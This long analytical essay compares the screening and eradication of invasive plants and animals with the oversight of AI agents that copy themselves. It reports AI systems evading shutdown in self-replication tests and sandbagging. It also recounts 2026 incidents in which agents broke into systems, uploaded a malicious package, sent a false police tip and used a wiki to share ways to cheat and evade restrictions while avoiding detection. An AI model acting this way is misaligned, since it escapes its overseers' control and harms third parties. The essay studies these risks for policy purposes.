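Unlike most tests of the Australian system, part of this study is a forecast. Pabst and colleagues judged 24 mosquito species with no known history of invasion likely to be introduced somewhere new, and 17 of these likely to establish themselves as well. Nobody knows yet which will do so, so the outcomes can't have influenced the scores.

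## What would a score for AI agents before release have to ask?

A questionnaire for AI agents could follow the Australian one for weeds. It could cover where an agent can run, whether it can copy itself, how it gets computing power, and what earlier versions did. It would also need to cover whether the agent copies itself when nobody has told it to, a question that makes no sense for plants.

### Questions with a possible test

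The most tested ability is setting up a working copy or a helper on another machine. The UK AI Security Institute, Palisade Research and Anthropic have all published tests of it, mostly under conditions that made the task easier. Each test measures an agent with a particular harness, and someone may build a better harness a month later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, therefore treats a single test result as a lower limit on what a model can do. For an open-weight model, an assessor would have to assume the best harness anyone could attach, because the developer can't control which harness other people use.

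An assessor would also need to know whether the whole agent, including its model, can run on hardware that the developer doesn't control. That depends on how well the developer guards the weights if the model is closed, and mainly on the model's size if the weights are open. Anthropic's trial on nine types of machine comes closest to testing this, but it covered only devices the researchers chose, and someone may later compress a large model to fit on cheaper ones.

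The ability to gain money or computing power is harder to test. The UK institute's tests covered getting computing power from a cloud provider. A tester could also give an agent a small budget and see whether its income covered its costs after a month. But honest earnings would reveal little about whether the agent could steal resources, as the Toronto worm stole computing power. One example in OpenAI's highest risk tier for loss of control is a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures", an ability that can't be measured in a test without defenders.

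The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested whether agents copy themselves unasked. For the February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the team gave 21 model variants the job of keeping a service running while an automated process kept shutting down its copies. The process also shut down any new copies in the same group, so an agent had to set up a separate group to succeed. Eighteen of the 21 variants started at least one extra copy in some trials, but only seven ever set up a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 20% and created more surplus copies than any other model.

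The instructions told the agents to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service available, so making copies was a reasonable way to do the job. The test is therefore better evidence of how far agents exceed what a job requires than of whether they would copy themselves without such a job. Conditions also affected copying in the laboratory's earlier tests, where a shortage of computing resources reduced it in some models and a threat of shutdown could bring it back even when the instructions prohibited it. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this problem, known as sandbagging, as one that needs more research.

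Ease of recall is simple to test for a hosted agent. A tester orders it to stop and times how long the last copy takes to do so. Stone and Stone propose a similar test for robots, in which a regulator asks the owner to give the robot an instruction. If the robot doesn't carry it out in time, the owner has failed to show control. OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

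But somebody has to notice the problem first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for sending an alert after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work, so the process can take up to an hour, about 100 times as long as the stop itself. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November OpenAI was also stopping work automatically if its monitoring found that a model in training had reached the internet. A recall drill would miss any copies that the owner doesn't know about, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

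### A new model has little history

The most useful question in weed screening, whether the plant is a weed elsewhere, has only a weak counterpart for agents. It works for plants because a species stays much the same in a new country, whereas developers release a new model because it can do things the previous one couldn't. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating, so the records of earlier models would have been a poor guide to what Astra could do.

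Closely related models can also behave differently. In the Shanghai test, the two smaller Llama 3.1 models never started an extra copy, while the largest did so in 60% of trials. Results can also vary with a model's settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate group in 70% of trials without extended reasoning and in 40% with it. All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials each, so the difference between the two settings could be chance.

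Agents can also change after release, so a score from before release can become somewhat inaccurate. The Shanghai team let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours, and some of them rewrote the files that hold their core instructions. The team then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. All four resisted the attacks better than before, some slightly and others considerably. For example, the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 13% of the time, down from 23%. The change was an improvement in this case, perhaps because many Moltbook posts discussed security.

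A developer can give a new agent some history by releasing it in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research in closed environments, use inside the company, and release to the public. Months of internal use would give the agent a record, much as years in a botanical garden do for a plant. If the agent tried to spread during that time, that would be a strong reason not to release it. If it didn't, that should count only slightly in its favor, because it may have had little opportunity.

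### An illustrative scoresheet

The scoresheet below is an illustration with invented, untested point values. An unknown answer is scored as the riskier one, except on the question about the record, where it gets zero. OpenAI has followed a similar rule, treating some models as having crossed a risk threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

The hosted assistant answers customers' questions on its developer's servers and can't copy itself. Anyone can download the open-weight agent, which comes with a harness that lets it rent servers. Nobody has tested whether this agent copies itself without being asked.

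| Question | Weed counterpart | Points | Hosted assistant | Open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it set up a working copy or helper on another machine? | Reproduction | yes +3, no −1 | no, −1 | yes, +3 |
| Can all of it run on hardware its developer doesn't control? | Climate | yes +2, no −1 | no, −1 | yes, +2 |
| Can it gain money or computing power without a person's approval? | Persistence | yes +2, no −1 | no, −1 | yes, +2 |
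| Does it copy itself or take resources unasked in tests? | Unwelcome traits | yes +2, no 0 | no, 0 | unknown, +2 |
| Can someone stop every copy within an hour? | Domestication | yes −3, no +3 | yes, −3 | no, +3 |
| Have earlier versions spread or taken resources without permission? | Weed elsewhere | yes +2, no 0 | no, 0 | unknown, 0 |
| Total | | | −6 | +12 |

Under Australia's cut-offs, an assessor would accept the assistant, which scores below 1, and reject the open-weight agent, which scores above 6. If the assistant's developer then let it start helpers on other servers and pay for them without asking, the first answer would change from −1 to +3 and the third from −1 to +2. The total would rise to 1, and the assistant would need further evaluation even though its model is the same. An assessor would therefore have to score an agent together with its tools and permissions, and score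 it again when those change.

Like the weed questionnaire, the sheet can count one trait twice. The answers about hardware and recall both depend largely on whether the weights are public, and together they account for 9 of the 18 points that separate the two agents. Adding up points also suits agents poorly, because an agent inclined to copy itself gets two points even if it has no means of doing so. A rule against releasing any agent that can copy itself and that nobody can recall would be simpler and might catch most of the same cases.

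Australia could test its questionnaire on 370 plants with known histories. No such collection of agents exists, so nobody could say how often this scoresheet would be right. It would mainly be useful for showing which questions we can't yet answer.

### How companies and governments treat self-replication

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The first version included the subject in a broader category, Model Autonomy. The 2025 version moved it to a list of research topics, which do not have the "High" and "Critical" thresholds that require safeguards for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A risk gets such thresholds only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible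 to remedy. OpenAI wrote that its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough to qualify.

The definition would at first leave out a population of agents that spread quietly, because severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Defining a species as invasive only once it has done damage creates the same problem. The definition also excludes replication that uses abilities OpenAI tracks in other categories. The Toronto worm would therefore fall under the hacking category, while the definition might cover an agent that rented servers with money from fraud.

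The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that replication is worrying even if nobody can identify a particular harm it would cause. He wrote that preparing only for attacks one can describe in detail is bound to fail. OpenAI's position has some merit, since a company can't set a useful threshold for something it can't measure. That reason has weakened since April 2025, because researchers have published several replication tests.

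OpenAI's later framework for Californian and European rules includes three tiers for loss of control. Only the examples for the highest tier mention acquiring resources and expanding. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement. The framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It is unclear whether thousands of small thefts by copies of one agent would count as a single incident.

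After the July incident, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also wrote that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. The strictest controls applied to Astra because of its hacking ability, not because of any replication threshold. These controls should also make an escape less likely, but they protect against replication only indirectly.

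Anthropic and Google DeepMind both began with an explicit replication threshold and later dropped it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for general autonomy. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, but the February 2025 version had no replication threshold. Both companies put more weight on AI that could automate AI research.

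The Shanghai AI Laboratory has kept self-replication as a separate risk area, alongside others such as hacking and deception. However, it tested replication only in models from 2025 and earlier, not in the newer ones, such as GPT-5.2, that it tested for other risks. The team also acknowledges that someone who tried harder might get the models to do more than its tests did.

Governments test some models before release. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order from June 2026 that provides for classified tests to identify the most advanced models, and for voluntary government access to them before release. Under the order, these provisions don't authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has tested models' ability to replicate. Unlike Australia's screening of plants, neither arrangement requires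 approval before release.

### Banned lists and permitted lists

The United States mostly uses banned lists for animals. Under the Lacey Act, importers need a permit for species that the government has listed as injurious, but other species can generally come in. Banned lists tend to be late because someone usually has to see the damage first. In 2021 Florida's wildlife commission voted to put Burmese pythons and other reptiles on a list of high-risk species, more than 35 years after the release that probably founded the Everglades population. A 2022 US House bill would have allowed emergency import bans of up to three years, but that version didn't become law.

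Australia bars plant imports by default and allows only those on a permitted list. New Zealand applies the same principle beyond plants. A 1996 law requires approval to bring in any organism that was not present in the country just before the end of July 1998.

A banned list of named AI models would be easy to get around, because someone can alter a model slightly and release it under another name. A permitted list would also be unreliable, because an approved model can become dangerous when given new tools. Requiring all agents to be on a permitted list would also mean assessing a huge number of harmless ones.

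The default could instead depend on what an agent can do. Agents that can't create copies or gain resources by themselves would need no approval, while the others couldn't be released until someone had assessed them. Refusing those agents would often sacrifice little, because an agent that needs a person's permission to start each copy can do much of the same work. Refusal would be a greater loss in jobs such as running large computer systems, where software already starts and stops copies many times a day. An assessor could approve agents for those jobs within a fixed budget on the owner's account.

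For open-weight models, approval would have to come before publication, because banning a model later wouldn't recall the copies already downloaded. The assessor would also have to consider what the model could do when other people run it, including people in countries that don't require approval.

### Licences, tags and bounties

Stone and Stone propose several layers of control for AI-driven robots, based partly on the rules for exotic pets. Inventors, manufacturers and owners of risky robots would each need a licence, and so would every design. Each robot would carry a tag linking it to its owner, who might have to buy insurance or pay a bond against damage. Some robots would need a kill switch or parts that wear out. Releasing a dangerous robot without control could be a crime.

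Stone and Stone's most distinctive proposal is the bounty. They would collect a fee for each robot in advance, based on how hard it would be to find and remove, and hold the money for whoever caught it. An owner who disposed of a robot properly would get some or all of the fee back. Florida has a bounty for Burmese pythons, and pays approved hunters an hourly wage plus at least $50 for each python longer than four feet, and $200 for an active nest. But nobody made the pet trade set money aside for this before the snakes escaped.

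This works less well for software that copies itself. If a licence costs $1,000 and the bounty is $50 per copy, the fee covers the removal of 20 copies. Zhou and Freeman thought a large network of hijacked devices could hold 133,000 copies. Bounties for removing that many would cost $6.65 million, the fees from 6,650 licensed agents. People could also make copies to claim the bounty, at almost no cost. Paying only for tags that the regulator had listed as lost would reduce this fraud, but illegal copies might have no tag or share their parent's. Proving removal is also harder than with pythons, because a hunter can hand in a dead python but someone who deletes an agent can't easily prove that no copy remains.

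Licensing manufacturers has a similar weakness, because a self-propagating agent makes its own copies. The proposal's rule on abandonment is more useful for software. An owner who couldn't show that a robot was still under control would count as having abandoned it, so the authorities wouldn't have to prove that it had escaped. The owner of a risky agent might have to show that it was under control daily or even continuously.

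### Registering agents and capping their copies

In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed a register for software agents and robots. Each agent's entry would link it to a legally responsible person or company. A machine-readable contract would state whether the agent could copy itself, for what purpose, how many copies it could make and over how many generations, where they could run, and how much they could spend. Software would check the contract before the agent made each copy. Every copy would need its own entry under its parent's and could have no more authority than its parent. If the responsible person withdrew the parent's authority, its descendants would lose theirs too.

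A cap needs a limit on generations as well as on copies. If each agent may make b copies over d generations, the largest possible total is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ.

If each agent can make ten copies, a single agent and its descendants can total at most 111 after two generations and 1,111 after three. The larger total is above the threshold of 463 cooperating agents in Crawley and Tanaka's example. The proposal also allows ceilings for a whole group, but each deployer would choose its own limits, subject to legal minimum requirements, so a regulator would have to add up the entries to find the total across all deployers.

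Such a register could also supply the list of releases needed to calculate a base rate for agents. Researchers would need access to more than the public record, though, because Blycha and colleagues propose keeping names and contract terms out of it.

The register can't stop someone from copying an open-weight model onto outside hardware, as its proposers acknowledge. It relies on banks, cloud companies and other businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents. That would hinder an agent that had to earn and spend money, but would do little to stop a worm that ran on stolen machines. An unregistered agent might also pose as a human customer wherever businesses still served people online. The benefit depends on how many agents and businesses join, so early members would take on the burden of joining before the register offered much protection. Simulations to measure the benefit have yet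 to be run.

Other proposals rely less on checking each action in advance. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, whose plan Blycha and colleagues discuss, suggests three levels of registration, with a bond required at the highest. The European Union already requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market. Its database records the system and its provider but not what the system does afterwards, and it probably leaves out most agents. A bond could pay for damage even if the checks on copying had failed, as long as someone could trace the copy to whoever posted the bond.

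## How long can a spreading population go unnoticed?

Approving or registering an agent does not settle how long someone should monitor it after release. Some introduced plants took longer than a human lifetime to start spreading. Biologists call the time between a species' introduction or establishment and its rapid spread a lag phase. Estimates of its length range from a few years to more than four centuries, partly because researchers use different start and end points.

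### Decades or centuries

Some of the longest lags come from Brandenburg, the German state around Berlin. The ecologist Ingo Kowarik measured the time between each foreign tree or shrub's first planting there and the first record of it growing wild. *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation* (Brändle and Brandl, 2012) lists 53 of these species. Their average lag is about 153 years, but black cherry escaped after 29 years and the peach after 415. Kowarik's 1995 analysis gave averages of 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* repeats those averages but notes that the true dates of introduction and escape are often unknown, and that decades can pass between published lists of wild plants. Its own evidence, from experimental plantings in Hawai'i, points to much shorter lags.

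Kowarik measured how long plants stayed in gardens before they escaped, whereas most researchers measure the time from a plant's first appearance in the wild to the start of its rapid spread. The choice of start and end points matters a lot for the eastern white pine. It escaped in Brandenburg 117 years after it was first planted there, but people in central Europe didn't notice that it was invasive until 250 years after foresters introduced it, according to UC Weed Science's *Lag times in plant invasions*.

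Researchers mostly measure lags in the wild using herbarium specimens, which are dried plants labelled with a date and place. *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions* (Aikio et al., 2010) found a lag in nearly all of 105 weeds in New Zealand. The lags averaged 20 to 30 years, and only 4% of the weeds had one longer than 40 years. Larkin (2012) found lags in 77% of 257 datasets from the upper Midwest of the United States, averaging 47 years.

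Both studies probably found far too many lags. They fitted curves to the running total of specimens, which carries any error in one year's count into every later year. The curves also assumed that collecting jumps suddenly when a lag ends, although a plant that has just begun to spread is still rare. In *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens reanalysed the same data using yearly counts. They adjusted for the total number of foreign plants that botanists collected each year, so that an increase in collecting wouldn't look like a plant spreading. They found lags in only 28% of the New Zealand series and 40% of the Midwestern ones.

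*Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 5,711 records, each covering one species in one of nine regions. It found lags in 35% of them, lasting 40 years on average. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in the United Kingdom, where it was first recorded in 1613. Mesgaran worked on both papers, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

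| Data | Plants | Share with a lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowarik, as listed by Brändle and Brandl | 53 trees and shrubs, Brandenburg | not measured | 153 years, from planting to escape |
| Aikio and colleagues | 105 weeds, New Zealand | at least 95%; 28% on reanalysis | 20–30 years |
| Larkin | 257 datasets, upper Midwest | 77%; 40% on reanalysis | 47 years |
| Robeck and colleagues | 5,711 records, nine regions | 35% | 40 years |

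The 35% leaves out plants still in their lag phase, because the method can detect a lag only after faster growth has begun. It also covers only established species with at least 15 specimens. Whether a plant had a lag in one country is a poor guide to whether it will have one in another. Of 1,292 species with records from several regions, 58% had a lag in some regions but not in others, 12% had one in every region, and 30% had none.

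### Growth that looks like waiting

A population that doubles at a constant rate can seem to do nothing for most of its history. Suppose a shrub starts as one plant and doubles every five years. There are 32 plants after 25 years, 256 after 40 years and about 1,000 after 50. If botanists notice the shrub only when there are 1,000, they will see nothing for half a century and then watch another 1,000 plants appear in five years. Yet the growth rate has never changed. The time that such a population stays hidden is

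hidden time = doubling time × log₂(detectable size / starting size).

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Growing from one unit to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, which is 50 years at five years per doubling or 30 days at three days per doubling. The last row of the table uses the Toronto worm's average doubling time in its test network.

| Doubling time | From 1 to 1,000 | From 1 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 |
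|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 years | 33 years | 17 years |
| 3 days | 30 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| 1.6 days | 16 days | 11 days | 5 days |

Monitoring that is ten times more sensitive would detect the population at 100 units instead of 1,000, which is only about three doublings earlier. That is 17 years for the shrub but ten days for agents whose population doubles every three days.

The formula gives the time until a population could be found, so someone who checks only occasionally will find it later. A yearly survey is frequent enough for the shrub because it grows by only about 15% between visits. If a population doubles every three days, a monthly scan that can detect 1,000 copies might first find it at any size from 1,000 to about a million copies. With a weekly scan, the maximum would be about 5,000.

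Ecologists disagree about whether to call steady doubling a lag. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, calls it an inherent lag and distinguishes it from prolonged lags, in which a species stays rare for decades before increasing rapidly. *Population growth lags in introduced species* uses the same division. Hyndman and colleagues reject the idea of an inherent lag because they define a lag as requiring a change in growth rate. The distinction matters for forecasting because, if growth is steady, a few accurate early counts are enough to predict when the population will become a problem. During a prolonged lag, early counts stay roughly flat and can't be used to predict when rapid growth will begin.

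### The Burmese python

Someone found a Burmese python in Florida's Everglades in 1979, and a breeding population had probably formed by the mid-1980s, but biologists did not recognise it as established until 2000. Pythons were popular pets, so each sighting could be explained as a recent escape. The snakes are also hard to find because they are well camouflaged and spend much of their time in places that people rarely enter. The US Geological Survey puts the chance of detecting an individual python at below 1%.

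A low detection rate raises the detectable size in the formula. Suppose ten pythons founded the population in 1985 and it doubled every two years. By 2000 there would have been about 1,800 snakes, but searchers who found 1% of them would have seen only 18. If they had found 10%, they would have seen 18 six to seven years earlier.

The pythons' effect on other animals was easier to see than the pythons themselves. Road surveys from 2003 to 2011 recorded about 99% fewer raccoons than surveys in the 1990s. By then the pythons had spread across a large area of swamp.

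Late detection also distorts the plant records. The first South African herbarium specimen of serrated tussock, a weedy grass, dates from 1952, but farmers had known the plant since before 1930. Hyndman and colleagues also tested their method on sea rocket, a beach plant with unusually good Australian records. The method indicated a lag, but the specimens' locations showed that the plant was spreading rapidly across the continent during that time.

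### What ends a real lag

Some populations grow slowly at first and then speed up. An Allee effect may hold back a small population, for example when its plants are too scattered for pollination, until new arrivals raise its numbers.

Other species may need time to adapt before they spread. Brändle and Brandl found that trees and shrubs with extra sets of chromosomes, which can make it easier to evolve, escaped from cultivation sooner, but the relationship was weak and explained about 15% of the variation in lag. If adaptation caused the lag, shrubs should also escape sooner than trees, because their generations are shorter. Kowarik's averages fit that prediction, but Brändle and Brandl found no significant difference after accounting for when each species arrived.

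A new introduction can also bring in better-adapted individuals without any evolution on the spot, as Austin's wild rabbits probably did in Australia.

A lag can also end because conditions change. UC Weed Science cites fires that helped cheatgrass and unusually wet seasons that helped red brome, both weedy grasses of the American West. Or the species may reach a place that suits it better. Robeck and colleagues compared the climates in which botanists collected each species during and after its lag. For 446 of the 553 species with enough records, the average climate of the collection sites differed significantly between the two periods, and it was usually colder after the lag.

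Any spreading plant will reach new climates, so this shift could have been a result of the spread rather than its cause. To check, the team split the records of 1,849 species without a lag at a random point into an earlier and a later part, and found smaller shifts. That supports the idea that the lag in some species lasted until they reached a better climate, although the team could not rule out problems with sampling.

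### Invasion debt

Because lags can be long, the species causing trouble today may reflect trade from several generations ago. Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011), in *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*, tested this in 28 European countries, using ten groups of organisms from mosses to mammals. The number of foreign species established in a country was more closely related to measures of its economic activity in 1900 than in 2000, although most introductions happened after 1950. Recent activity mattered more for birds and insects, which disperse well. Essl and colleagues concluded that the full effects of current trade would probably take several decades to appear.

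The comparison between countries can't show that lags alone produced the pattern, since countries that were rich in 1900 may also have been recording species for longer. But the idea of an invasion debt doesn't depend on this comparison. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* explains the debt with a hazard function, which gives the chance that a species not yet established in the wild will establish itself in a given year. If a country's gardens hold 1,000 such foreign species and each has a 0.5% chance, about five will establish themselves next year. A ban on imports wouldn't change that number, because all 1,000 are already there.

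The same paper predicts that lags get shorter as people plant more, and its data on plant introductions support this. Lags from the 18th and 19th centuries may therefore be longer than those of modern introductions.

Watching for decades is also hard to sustain. Mesgaran told UC Davis, "The longer it is dormant, we're more likely to ignore it."

### Which causes apply to AI agents

Any population of agents that could sustain itself would double steadily, but it would stay hidden for weeks instead of decades. A small-population effect is possible if agents need to cooperate, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model. Agents could adapt much faster than plants because they can leave notes for their successors, as they did in Zhou and Freeman's hardware experiment.

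For open-weight models, the most important cause is probably a changed environment. The published parameters stay the same, but people keep building better harnesses and researchers keep publishing new software flaws. The Toronto worm's small model, for example, depended on an elaborate harness. Someone who tested that model with a simple harness might have correctly concluded that it was harmless with that harness, but thousands of people could have had copies by the time a better harness appeared.

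A model can also move to a new environment, much as a plant can reach a better climate. An agent that answers customers' emails may show no sign of spreading for a year because it has no tools to do so. If someone then gives the same model a harness that can rent servers, its record from that year is almost irrelevant to whether it will spread.

Downloaded models may therefore carry something like an invasion debt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 capable open-weight models are in circulation and that each has a 0.2% chance per year of becoming able to spread because someone builds the right harness. On average, one model a year would become able to spread, and halting new releases wouldn't change next year's figure. In practice the chance wouldn't stay constant. A good harness might work with many models, so several could gain the ability to spread in the same month.

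Other changes would reduce the debt, because defenders patch old flaws and people stop using old models, whereas a garden shrub keeps its ability to spread. Whether the debt grows depends on whether harnesses improve faster than defences, which nobody has measured. A hosted model adds much less to the debt, because its developer can withdraw it unless someone has stolen the weights.

### How long people took to notice agents in 2026

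Several incidents in 2026 give an idea of how quickly people notice agents doing something unintended. None involved a self-sustaining population, and the AI companies running the agents could have stopped them.

In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a hacking test. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts in July and disclosed three other incidents, but the scan missed the set of transcripts that contained this one. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months when staff found it in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

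Automated monitoring can also fail when the record is complete. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that review a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model's reasoning rested on the premise that the internet was a simulation, and the monitors' assessment relied on the same premise.

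In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The longest-running activity that outsiders discovered took place on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits there, starting in May. The agents used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. According to people familiar with the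 matter, OpenAI had learned of the activity some weeks before the Reuters report. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI confirmed the activity only after that report. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* notes that OpenAI described it as a misalignment incident, meaning that the agents had departed from their instructions or safety rules.

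The wiki's moderator had noticed the edits much earlier and began deleting pages in June. The agents responded by making backup pages. But the moderator could only remove pages, and OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, apparently didn't yet know about them. Similarly, the South African farmers knew about the grass at least two decades before a specimen reached a herbarium. For agents, the delay that matters lasts until someone who can act finds out about them.

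The table shows how many times a population could have doubled during each delay if it doubled every three days.

| Incident | Delay | Possible doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | more than a week | at least 2 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | about 2 months, including reporting | about 20 |
| Edits on the German wiki, from May | at least 3 months, until outsiders found them | about 30 |
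| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January | about 7 months | about 70 |

Twenty doublings turn one copy into a million. Thirty would make a billion, so a real population would run out of suitable machines first.

A spreading population may be noticed sooner than these cases were, because it would affect more people every day and give them more chances to complain. A single false tip or a finished test leaves the same small trace for months. But a spreading population could also go unnoticed for longer. The companies had records of what their own agents did, and nobody has such records for hijacked television boxes. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions, but some agents on the wiki planned ways to avoid detection, and agents that hid well would be the most likely to last.

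### What a quiet trial can rule out

The formula can be rearranged to show which growth rates a trial release could rule out. If a population starts at one copy and monitors can detect it only once it reaches 1,000, a 90-day trial with no detections rules out steady growth with a doubling time shorter than about nine days. If the monitors can detect ten copies, it rules out doubling times up to about 27 days. Slower growth could still be under way. A trial can therefore provide good evidence against fast growth under the trial's conditions, provided that someone knows how many copies the monitors would miss.

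The trial's organisers could measure how reliably the monitoring team detects copies by hiding some harmless, marked ones and counting how many the team finds. If it finds two out of 20, its report of "no unauthorised copies" is weak evidence. Without such a check, when the team reports no copies, the organisers can't tell whether the agent spread undetected.

A trial provides much less evidence about changes that haven't happened yet. If a model had a 20% chance each year of becoming able to spread because of a new harness, a three-month trial would still have about a 95% chance of ending before that happened. Extending the trial to a year would lower that chance only to 80%. Testing the model again whenever a much better harness appears would be more informative than running a longer trial with the old one.

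Crooks recommends assuming that any introduced species could do harm, however long it has been harmless. This advice is reasonable for a model that its developer can't recall, because the developer can run a trial only before publishing the weights. After that, the people who run the model don't have to tell anyone what happens. Taken literally, though, the advice would make every trial pointless, and most plants in Robeck and colleagues' data showed no lag.

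## When is eradication worth its cost?

Once someone notices a spreading population, the choice is usually between eradication and containment. Eradication means removing every individual from an area and stopping the species from coming back. Containment means keeping the population within limits, which requires spending every year. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien describe eradication as an intense, time-limited effort that, if it works, ends both the damage and the spending on control. They also report that, despite many attempts, nobody had yet eradicated a well-established introduced pest animal from any continent.

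### What eradication requires

Eradication requires removal to outpace growth at every population density, according to Panetta and Timmins in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*. This is hardest near the end, when the remaining plants are difficult to find. Suppose a weed's numbers grow by 50% a year and a crew then removes 40% of the plants. The population shrinks by 10% a year (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). If the crew finds only 30% once plants are scarce, the population grows by 5% a year (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The crew could keep the weed rare for as long as the money lasted, but could not eradicate it.

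The crew must also be able to reach every individual, including plants on private land and seeds buried in the soil. Small colonies of the spongy moth are a partial exception because they can die out after a spray kills most of the moths. Such exceptions may be uncommon, because strong Allee effects, in which a population shrinks once it falls below a certain size, seem to be rare in many groups of animals.

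Someone then has to find the survivors, or confirm that there are none. The US Department of Agriculture began programmes to eradicate the Mediterranean fruit fly from California in 1975, and they were still running decades later. Biologists disagreed about whether each outbreak came from newly arrived flies or from a population that earlier campaigns had missed. California needed better border checks if the flies were new arrivals and better searches if they were survivors.

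Finally, the species must not be able to return. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* treats this as the most important condition in every case, followed by the size of the infested area and how long the seeds survive.

An invasion of Darwin Harbour in northern Australia met all four conditions. In 1999 biologists found the Caribbean black-striped mussel in Cullen Bay, which covers 12.5 hectares, probably within six months of its arrival. The authorities quickly closed the bay and treated the water with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel did not reappear. By contrast, eradicating bitterweed in Queensland took 39 years, although its main site covered little more than 50 hectares.

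### How often campaigns succeed

The size of the infested area is the best-supported predictor of whether eradication will succeed. In 2002 Rejmánek and Pitcairn reviewed campaigns against weeds in California. Eradication usually succeeded when the infestation was smaller than one hectare, but only a quarter to a third of attempts succeeded on infestations between one and 1,000 hectares. The work needed rose so quickly with area that they thought eradication was very unlikely to succeed above 1,000 hectares with the resources agencies usually commit.

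Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested several common beliefs about eradication on 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Overall, 49% succeeded. Campaigns against a single small outbreak succeeded more often than regional or national ones, and 32% of the national campaigns succeeded. The speed of the response, the quality of prior planning and whether the campaign took place on an island made no significant difference.

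The surprising finding about speed doesn't show that delay is harmless. When nobody knew the arrival date, the team measured reaction time from the first record, so a quick response to a pest that had spread unseen for ten years would count as fast. Authorities also began work within a year in 74% of the campaigns, which left few slow responses to compare. The result does suggest that a fast start helps little if the population is already widespread.

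| Campaigns | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Weeds in California, under 1 hectare | most |
| Weeds in California, 1 to 1,000 hectares | 25–33% |
| Plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, 26 countries | 49% |
| National campaigns within that group | 32% |
| Plants on the Galápagos Islands | 13% |
| Vertebrates on islands worldwide | 90% of those with a known result |

These rates cover only campaigns that someone thought worth starting, so they are probably higher than the rates for all invasions. In Pluess and colleagues' data, 62% of campaigns were in artificial habitats such as farms and glasshouses, which are easier to search than forests. On the other hand, the team counted every campaign still running in 2009 as a failure.

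### Spending before and after an invasion

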